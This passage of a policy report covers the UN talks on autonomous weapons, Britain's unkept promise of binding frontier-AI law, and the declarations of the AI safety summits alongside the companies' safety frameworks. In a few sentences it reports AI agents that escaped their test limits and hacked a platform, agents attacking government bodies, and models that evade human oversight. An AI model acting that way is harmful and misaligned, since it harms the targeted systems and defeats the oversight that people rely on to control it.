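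By Tuesday governments had begun to state their positions on the mandate. Pakistan said that one decision would determine the convention's credibility. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. At mid-week Stop Killer Robots published its count as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although according to Jurist's description the figure also includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

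The decisive talks took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgement of motives calls for some caution. His account of the sequence of drafts is more precise, and anyone who attended could correct it.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | |
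| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Both the verb and the legal form were open again |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding "elements" | No presumption that the result would be a protocol |
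| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", and no prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that his instructions from Moscow did not allow him to accept negotiations of any kind. This gave him the advantage that Schelling described, because the other delegations had to choose between a weaker text and none. Outsiders cannot tell whether his instructions were really that strict.

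The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may make little difference to the drafting, since delegates can bargain over a text under either verb. But governments that agree to negotiate have accepted that they are working towards an agreement, and others can later accuse them of acting in bad faith. The nuclear powers have faced that accusation over Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. Russia and the United States may not have wanted to give campaigners another commitment to negotiate that they could cite.

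Supporters of a treaty could also have used the veto. Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate that was not aimed at a protocol, and in September Panama had said that if the old mandate continued, the group should meet for no more than five days a year. A single objection on Saturday morning would have ended the group's mandate. But governments such as Germany, which wanted to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, would then have had no talks at all.

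### What the missed target did

The clearest change since 2023 is in declared support for negotiating from the group's draft, which grew from 42 states to 76 in one year. The general idea was already popular, and votes in the First Committee hardly moved over four years, so the target did not make it more popular.

The target probably contributed to that growth, but nobody can say how much. The expert group's mandate was to expire at the end of 2026 whatever Guterres said, which gave governments a separate reason to declare their positions. The members hold a review conference every five years, so the group would probably have reported in 2026 anyway. Coordinated diplomacy also contributed. Brazil gathered signatures for the joint statements, and the African members made a group statement.

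Support also shrinks as the request becomes more demanding. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on an "instrument", which could mean a voluntary code or a treaty. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some point backed a binding instrument, including countries outside the convention. Only 76 wanted to negotiate from the existing draft, and about a dozen backed the one-year deadline. A government can vote for the broad request without consequence if it expects Russia to block the rest.

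The draft text is a more solid result. Before 2024 the expert group had agreed only on general principles, but by 2026 it had agreed on a description of the weapons and on language about human control. However, the convention's members had asked for those elements and had been careful not to ask for a treaty. The group's successive mandates suggest slow movement. In 2021 it was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, could fairly call the new mandate a significant step forward.

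Guterres's date gave journalists and others a standard by which to call the same outcome a failure. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) described the efforts to set firm rules as having run aground. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, spoke of pushing the can down the road for two more years. The date created accountability, though more for UN officials such as Nakamitsu than for the United States and Russia, which had never accepted it.

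The campaign had already lowered its demand by then. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wanted negotiations finished by 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York asked for negotiations to begin that November. Governments met neither deadline. The new date of 2028 commits them to even less, because they will decide whether the text should be binding only after it is drafted.

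The missed target also strengthened the existing case for moving treaty talks out of the convention. After the 2021 conference failed to open negotiations, Fortune (2021) reported hopes that the subject would move to a forum where a handful of states could not block progress. In October 2026 Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. The day before the review conference opened, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process.

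Not every supporter of a treaty wants to move the talks out of the convention. In September, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned in the same speech against moving the talks, arguing that only the convention brings together states with different security interests and technologies. South Korea asked only for further discussions under the convention and feared that rules made in several places would conflict. The countries with the most advanced weapons would not have to join talks held elsewhere.

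### Landmines and cluster munitions

Twice since the 1990s, governments frustrated with the convention have negotiated a weapons treaty outside it. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules on anti-personnel landmines but did not ban the mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments meeting in Ottawa to return by December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Many diplomats thought the date reckless. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they refused the exceptions the United States wanted. In December, 122 states signed.

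The effort to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar course. In November 2006 the convention's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted one in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it that December.

Axworthy and the Norwegians set dates as ambitious as Guterres's and met them in about 14 and 22 months, while Guterres had allowed almost three and a half years. Canada and Norway succeeded because they invited countries that already wanted a ban and let them proceed without the rest. The supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons stayed in a forum where its strongest opponents also had to agree. A binding treaty by 2026 was therefore unachievable within the convention, though probably achievable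 among willing states. Guterres could not have convened such a process without a government willing to lead it, and the states that supported his date chose to keep negotiating with the major powers.

The drawback of leaving the convention is that the major powers stay out of the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The bans still had effects. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for years the United States limited its own use of mines without joining. The cluster munitions treaty also helped its members resist a weaker agreement inside the convention. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol there that would have allowed some cluster munitions, and about 50 states refused it because they already had a better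 treaty to protect. In November 2026 the supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty, which made a weak mandate harder to turn down.

A mine ban is also easier to apply. Inspectors can count mines and watch a member state destroy them. Autonomy often depends on software, so the same drone may need an operator's approval for each strike one day and choose its own targets the next. Without the cooperation of the main producers, it would be hard to tell which mode an army was using, and harder still to shame a government for using the autonomous one.

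The landmine treaty has recently lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and their governments argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while their neighbour kept it. Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both. The landmine treaty still has around 160 members, but few of them expect an invasion.

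These departures are an argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons that excludes Russia. The countries under the greatest threat would be asked to give up drones that Russia could keep, while both sides in Ukraine are trying to make theirs work without a radio link. The treaty might accommodate these countries by prohibiting only weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and regulating the rest, as Guterres and the ICRC propose. The Baltic states might find those terms easier to accept than a total ban. The drafters of the landmine treaty rejected exceptions on principle, and for a quarter of a century the treaty lost few members as a result.

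## Britain's promise of a binding law for powerful AI models

A British law on AI needed only a majority in Parliament, unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons, which needed the consent of governments that did not want one. Labour won a very large majority in the 2024 general election. Its manifesto, as quoted in Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which Labour said would make the development and use of AI safe. The same sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. By early December 2026 ministers had banned the deepfakes but had not introduced a bill on the companies.

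### From the manifesto to a King's Speech without a bill

Labour had a fairly definite law in mind before the election. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data with the government. Companies planning to build a system above a certain level of capability would also have to tell the government and test the system for safety under independent oversight.

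The manifesto had promised a law, but a month later the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Three lawyers, Deniston, Edwards and Bond, noted that day in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the press had expected a named AI bill and that even the briefing notes did not describe the law's contents. They thought a new government with many priorities might not yet have worked out the details. Nine days later Kyle promised to consult on the proposals "shortly".

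The government planned a short bill that, according to Tech Monitor, would have covered large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and required companies to submit them to the AI Security Institute. Ministers postponed it because they wanted British rules to match American ones and did not want to deter AI companies from expanding in Britain. In 2025 Kyle planned a broader bill, covering safety and copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

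Adding copyright must have made the bill harder to write. The short version would have bound a few companies, while the broader one also had to settle a dispute between AI developers and the creative industries over a plan to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Kate Bush supported campaigns against the plan, and the House of Lords was already fighting the government over it in a separate data bill.

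The King's Speech opened the new session on 13 May 2026. Jones found that it included bills on cybersecurity, health data, police reform and digital identity, but none on AI. Keir Starmer was then facing the worst crisis of his time as prime minister, which may have made a contested AI bill less attractive.

### What Burnham's government did instead

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by September 2026. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table, but the government still did not introduce the bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outdo humans and perhaps escape their control. Britain lacked the energy and data centres to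 build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the copyright owner. Copyright law also offers little protection against models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Narayan's argument therefore barely applied to the companies the manifesto had promised to regulate, whose models mostly come from other countries.

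On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". To show that expertise matters as much as law, he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors to enforce them. But the inspectors also had legal powers, including a right to enter the mills. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred specialists but no such right.

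The same day, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. He wanted the government to learn more about AI incidents and near misses, including those in which people lose control of a system.

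Within about a week the government had tabled its clause on AI companies. The clause would allow inspections, and ministers could require developers to test their own models and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith explained that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and so come under the bill. She objected to the timing, because the government had added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which probably left Parliament one day to examine it. Ministers had been promising a public consultation on AI legislation since July 2024.

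Burnham's larger plan was international. In September he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 and then to develop a global code. On 30 November he gave MPs four principles to start the discussion, in an exchange Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Under these principles, people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. AI should also serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

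The AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham in a letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said that some people in the AI laboratories also wanted governments to intervene. A British law could enforce each of the four principles, at least in part, though none of them requires one.

### Reynolds's case against a law

Six days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest defence of the government's position in a BBC interview. Byrne and others wanted the law to require independent testing of frontier models before release. Reynolds argued against this, and the account of his argument below is drawn from several reports of the interview.

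1. Companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China.
2. Britain depends on these models.
3. If Britain imposed legal duties on their developers, it could lose access to the models.
4. A law that cost Britain the models would be counterproductive, because it would leave nobody to regulate.
5. Britain already oversees AI through the regulators of particular sectors.
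6. Britain should therefore not make testing before release a legal duty, and effective rules have to come from several countries together.

Reynolds is broadly right about where the models come from. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he used this concentration to argue that domestic legislation would have limited effect. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Reynolds also made a stronger claim, quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026), that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". That is wrong as a statement about legal power, because the European Union has passed an AI law far broader than the one Labour promised, and Reynolds's own government had tabled a clause that would apply to developers anywhere.

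There is strong evidence that Britain depends on foreign models for safety as well as growth. In two pilot programmes, government experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments. If Britain lost the newest models while its attackers kept them, its public services would be easier to hack, and a minister could reasonably fear that more than breaking a manifesto promise.

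The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that developers would withhold their models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith took this as evidence that regulation was already slowing British access. But Britain had no AI law of the kind Labour promised, while the EU did. If the EU's law caused the whole difference, it affected about four releases in every hundred. Even at the EU's rate, 89 of every 100 releases would arrive on time, so Britain would still have developers to regulate.

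The comparison has limits. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company would lose less by leaving it. A British law might also cause longer delays if it made developers wait for a government test before releasing a model, which the EU does not do. The figures also give equal weight to minor releases and a company's best new models, though losing one of the best might matter more to a country than losing ten minor ones.

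Developers already voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test some of their models before release, so a legal duty would add little testing in those cases. But it would stop companies from ending their cooperation if they dislike the findings, and it might require them to postpone a profitable release.

Narayan's October statement somewhat supports officials' fear that a new regulator would end this early access, since the government had spent several weeks negotiating with the companies and Washington to keep it. But the access was insecure even though Britain had no AI regulator at the time, so relying on goodwill also risked losing it.

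Reynolds also pointed to Britain's existing regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). These regulators can act against a hospital or bank that misuses AI, but they have less power over the company that built the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law did not target those who create AI systems, and that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations that use them. Funding is also a difficulty, as the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, one of these regulators, has been frozen for more than a decade.

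Reynolds's argument applies to his own government's clause. If legal duties drive developers away, a power to inspect them and impose sanctions might do so too. Ministers could answer that the clause concerns suppliers of essential services and lets ministers decide when to use the power, while the duty Reynolds rejected would apply to frontier models in general. But they would then be conceding that Britain can regulate foreign developers if it chooses its terms carefully.

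### Terms for AI sold in Britain

Byrne's reply, as Constantin reported it, relies on Parliament's power to regulate what companies sell in Britain. Countries regulate many imports this way. For example, a foreign carmaker has to meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain, although Parliament has no authority over its factory.

Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that examines Reynolds's department, and seven of its eleven members, including Byrne, belong to Labour. On 18 November 2026 the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The MPs accepted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. They concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company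 disagreed about safety, and they identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how much a British law could do about each gap without foreign help.

| Gap identified by the committee | What Parliament could do alone |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Write them into British law |
| No statutory powers of access to models | Make access a condition of sale in Britain |
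| No independent verification of safety claims | Make verification a condition of sale |
| Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release | Regulate work done in Britain, but very little of what happens abroad |
| No safety evidence before release | Require evidence before a model goes on sale in Britain |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Require reports from companies that sell in Britain |
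| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stop sales and services in Britain, but not elsewhere |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Very little, if a foreign developer publishes a model for anyone to download |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Let people sue in British courts, though a company without British assets may not pay |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protect employees in Britain |

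Most of the gaps are therefore at least partly within Parliament's power, but the main exceptions are among the most worrying. A company could lose control of a system during training in California before anyone sold it in Britain. British users can also obtain a Chinese open-weight model without a seller, because anyone can download its internal parameters and run it. The committee warned that such models are hard to control once released and that their low cost will probably speed their spread. Narayan had similarly said in October that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to isolate itself.

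Byrne's committee recommended five approaches together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. His reply therefore does not depend on a national law being enough by itself. The committee also called for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027. Byrne and Reynolds both want international rules, but they disagree about whether Britain should legislate while it waits for them.

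Reynolds and the committee also differ about the economic effect of regulation. Reynolds treats a law mainly as a threat to the supply of models. The committee was concerned about demand, because it thought businesses and public bodies would not adopt AI they did not trust. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and hoped that Britain could sell its skill in testing AI to other countries. A law might both increase trust and reduce supply, and nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger in Britain.

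### A dropped pledge with a real obstacle

Labour's majority is the strongest evidence that it could have kept the promise. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, so defeating an AI bill would have taken more than 80 Labour rebels even if every other MP had opposed it. A rebellion that large was possible, since more than 120 Labour MPs forced the government to retreat on welfare cuts in 2025. But the Labour MPs who spoke up about AI, such as Byrne, mostly wanted more legislation.

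The House of Lords would have been a smaller obstacle than usual to the AI bill, because by convention peers do not vote down a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. The government's copyright plans were not in the manifesto, so it could not easily invoke the convention for them, and attaching them to the bill would have weakened its position in the Lords.

Labour also had no coalition partner to satisfy, unlike the German parties that promised to outlaw autonomous weapons. British governments in this position kept most of their pledges in the study by Thomson and colleagues. The missing AI bill is therefore an exception, and a lack of parliamentary votes does not explain it.

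Labour's manifesto promise to "ensure" that AI was safe was unachievable, but the binding regulation it named as the means was within the party's power. The government banned sexually explicit deepfakes even though tools for making them also come from abroad and a British ban cannot remove all of those tools.

Ministers' reasons for not legislating changed. In 2025 they wanted to match American policy and to solve copyright in the same bill. In autumn 2026 Narayan said existing law already made the dangerous kind of development illegal, and in December Reynolds said no single country could pass the law. If the government had discovered in 2024 that the promise was impossible, it would presumably have said so from the start. It seems more likely that ministers decided the law's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and later called it impossible.

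Still, the law had probably become riskier for Britain. When Labour wrote its manifesto, Joe Biden was president and his government was also asking AI companies for safety commitments. Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025, was much more hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies. The models had also become more useful for defending computer networks, so losing access to them would do more harm. Labour could not have known all this in June 2024, although it did know that the leading companies were mostly American.

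The pledge is not formally broken yet, because the next general election is not due until 2029 and the government could still introduce a bill. If the cyber clause becomes law, researchers who score election pledges might count the promise as partly kept, since the government would have binding powers over at least some developers. A strict reader would object that the manifesto promised rules for the companies, while the clause only allows ministers to make them.

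The move to a G20 code makes failure easier to excuse, which in the earlier decision model makes an empty promise more attractive. If a government with a large majority fails to pass a law, voters can blame only the government. The G20 works by consensus, its members include the United States, China and Russia, and its declarations have no legal force. If the code fails, Burnham can blame any of these. He may still want it to succeed, since a presidency lets Britain choose what governments discuss, and some of the AI companies had told him they wanted common rules. But Britain now has even less control over the outcome than it had over the law.

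### What the critics won

Opposition politicians used the manifesto most directly. In September 2025 Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted it in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* and listed what the government had failed to produce, beginning with the bill and the consultation. She had asked in a written question when the consultation would appear, and received a general statement about the government's approach that gave no date. She also quoted statements by Kyle in July 2024 and the science minister Patrick Vallance a year later. Both used the same sentence, which began "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation".

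In spring 2026, a member of the House of Lords with a private bill on AI made a similar case in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, but quoted the weaker wording of the first King's Speech. After 20 months the government had produced no bill or consultation, and a draft expected at the end of 2024 had never appeared. The article also noted that ministers had said frontier AI would need new primary legislation. In a Lords debate that June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity across sectors but hesitating to do the same for AI safety.

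These critics wanted different laws. Olney wanted to give the AI Security Institute legal powers over the most advanced systems, which was close to the manifesto promise. The peer wanted a law covering the whole economy. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single regulator and protections throughout the AI supply chain when it announced its report in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The manifesto had promised rules only for the handful of leading companies, so ministers could reject the broader proposals without strictly breaking their word. The critics' differences may also have made delay easier, since no single bill would have satisfied everyone.

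Campaigners could also cite polling. Tech Monitor reported a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, in which 88 per cent of people wanted the government to be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks. More than 75 per cent preferred oversight by government or regulators to oversight by private companies alone. The peer cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89 per cent supported an independent regulator. These figures show that the promised law would have been popular, but not whether people remembered the promise or would change their vote over it. Ministers may have been able to postpone the law for so long because few people would.

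Parliament's committees got answers from ministers but no commitment. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan after AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Byrne sent his own questions twelve days later. Narayan (2026) replied to him that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not name a bill or a date.

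In October Byrne's committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would compare what it heard with the protections proposed in the cyber bill. Burnham's four principles echoed much of the committee's report, as Byrne told him. On 6 December Reynolds nonetheless rejected the legal duty that would have given the principle of independent checks legal force.

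The manifesto may have contributed little to these developments. The summary of *Guardrails for growth* does not quote it, and bases the case for legislation on recent incidents and the ten gaps. In the weeks before the cyber clause appeared, newspapers had reported AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings. The government would have faced pressure to act after that even if it had never promised an AI law. The clause also appeared in a bill about computer security, the subject of most of those incidents, only days after ministers had said they were considering changes to the bill.

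The pledge made delay embarrassing and gave opponents exact words to quote, but in the two years after the election the government produced neither a draft bill nor the promised consultation. When *Guardrails for growth* appeared, there was still no regulator for frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute still had no legal powers. The committee's report still listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of the gaps, about a month after the government had tabled its clause.

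## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain had tried to agree rules for powerful AI with other governments before Burnham planned his G20 code. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited governments and AI companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France held one in Paris in February 2025, and India held one in New Delhi a year later. Every summit ended with a declaration that has no legal force. At Seoul, sixteen companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

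### Four declarations

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Typical verbs | Promises with a date | Uses of the word "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | "Affirm", "resolve" | None, though governments expected to meet again in 2024 | 12 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither | "Recognise", "plan" | Ministers aimed to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 8 in the leaders' text |
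| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain | "Commend", "note" | None | 4 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "Take note", "recognise" | None | 0 |

The Bletchley text was mainly a shared description of a danger. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Getting the United States and China to sign the same statement was an achievement. But the governments promised only to study the risks together and build suitable national policies, which might differ, so they could keep most of that promise by sending officials to meetings.

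The ministers at Seoul were more specific. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names abilities that would make a model a severe risk, such as meaningfully helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which a model would be too risky without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Because the ministers had stated only an ambition, it was hard to accuse them of breaking a promise.

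China took part in the Seoul talks in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. It signed again in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused, according to ThePrint.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but it seems to have disliked the whole direction of the talks. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. The text was not very strict. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories commend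 the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but give more space to access to AI, jobs and energy.

The subject changed almost completely in New Delhi. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In the closest passage, governments say it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". Elsewhere they mostly take note of existing charters, platforms and playbooks. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the text came out, and the ministry's list later grew to 92. Companies at the summit made two new voluntary pledges. One was about sharing evidence of how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*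 (2026).

The number of signatories grew as the promises weakened. That fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states join agreements that require little of them, and it explains how the United States and Iran could both endorse the same text. But dilution is only part of the change. Many of the countries that joined later have no company developing frontier models, and they worry more about being left without the technology than about a disaster in a Californian laboratory. India chose its summit's subject partly with these countries in mind.

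### What the companies had to publish

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 were American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later.

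Each company had to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what companies should explain:

- the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, how it chose them, and examples of situations that would cross them
- how it would keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting it from theft
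- what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- how, if at all, governments, academics and others take part in assessing its models and its compliance.

The companies then committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This goes much further than anything governments promised at the four summits. It would require a company to give up a product it had spent heavily on, perhaps while its competitors released theirs.

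Several phrases soften the promise. A company may continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the company judges its own risk. It may also withhold commercially sensitive information and change its approach as the science develops. But it has to announce any change publicly and give its reasons, and under the text it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which gives outsiders something to check.

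### Who met the deadline

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta published its framework a week before the summit but still fell short because the framework left gaps.

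xAI had published only a draft. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and finished the document that August.

The situation had improved by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Published by the end of 2025 | Companies |
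|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the twenty companies had therefore done the most easily checked part of what they promised. Governing parties at least partly keep about the same share of their pledges. The three Chinese companies had no proper framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but neither did five companies from other countries. One of the Chinese companies, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had said it was working on a plan for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

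Some of the twelve frameworks would exist without the pledge. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in three countries, all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline, which probably produced some of these documents or at least brought them forward.

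### Could anyone keep the threshold promise?

A company can always decline to release a model, but knowing when to do so is harder. It has to find out what the model can do, judge whether its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and act on the answer, but the frameworks of 2025 were weak on all three.

Thresholds come in two main kinds. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a beginner real help with making a known biological weapon. Risk thresholds directly limit what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of a new model well, so companies mostly use capability thresholds, which tests can at least partly detect. Koessler (2024) argued that risk thresholds should play a more direct part in decisions if the estimates become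 more reliable.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 54 per cent. No company stated a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

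A definition of severe harm doesn't show how strict a company is unless the company also states what probability of that harm it will tolerate. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose two companies adopt that definition and consider an accident that would kill 5,000 people. One tolerates a 1 per cent chance of it each year, or 50 expected deaths a year, while the other tolerates one chance in a million, or 0.005 expected deaths. The second company is 10,000 times stricter under the same definition.

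Capability thresholds are often loosely worded too. Eight of the twelve companies had almost no numerical thresholds and relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI showed that more precision was possible, at least for AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

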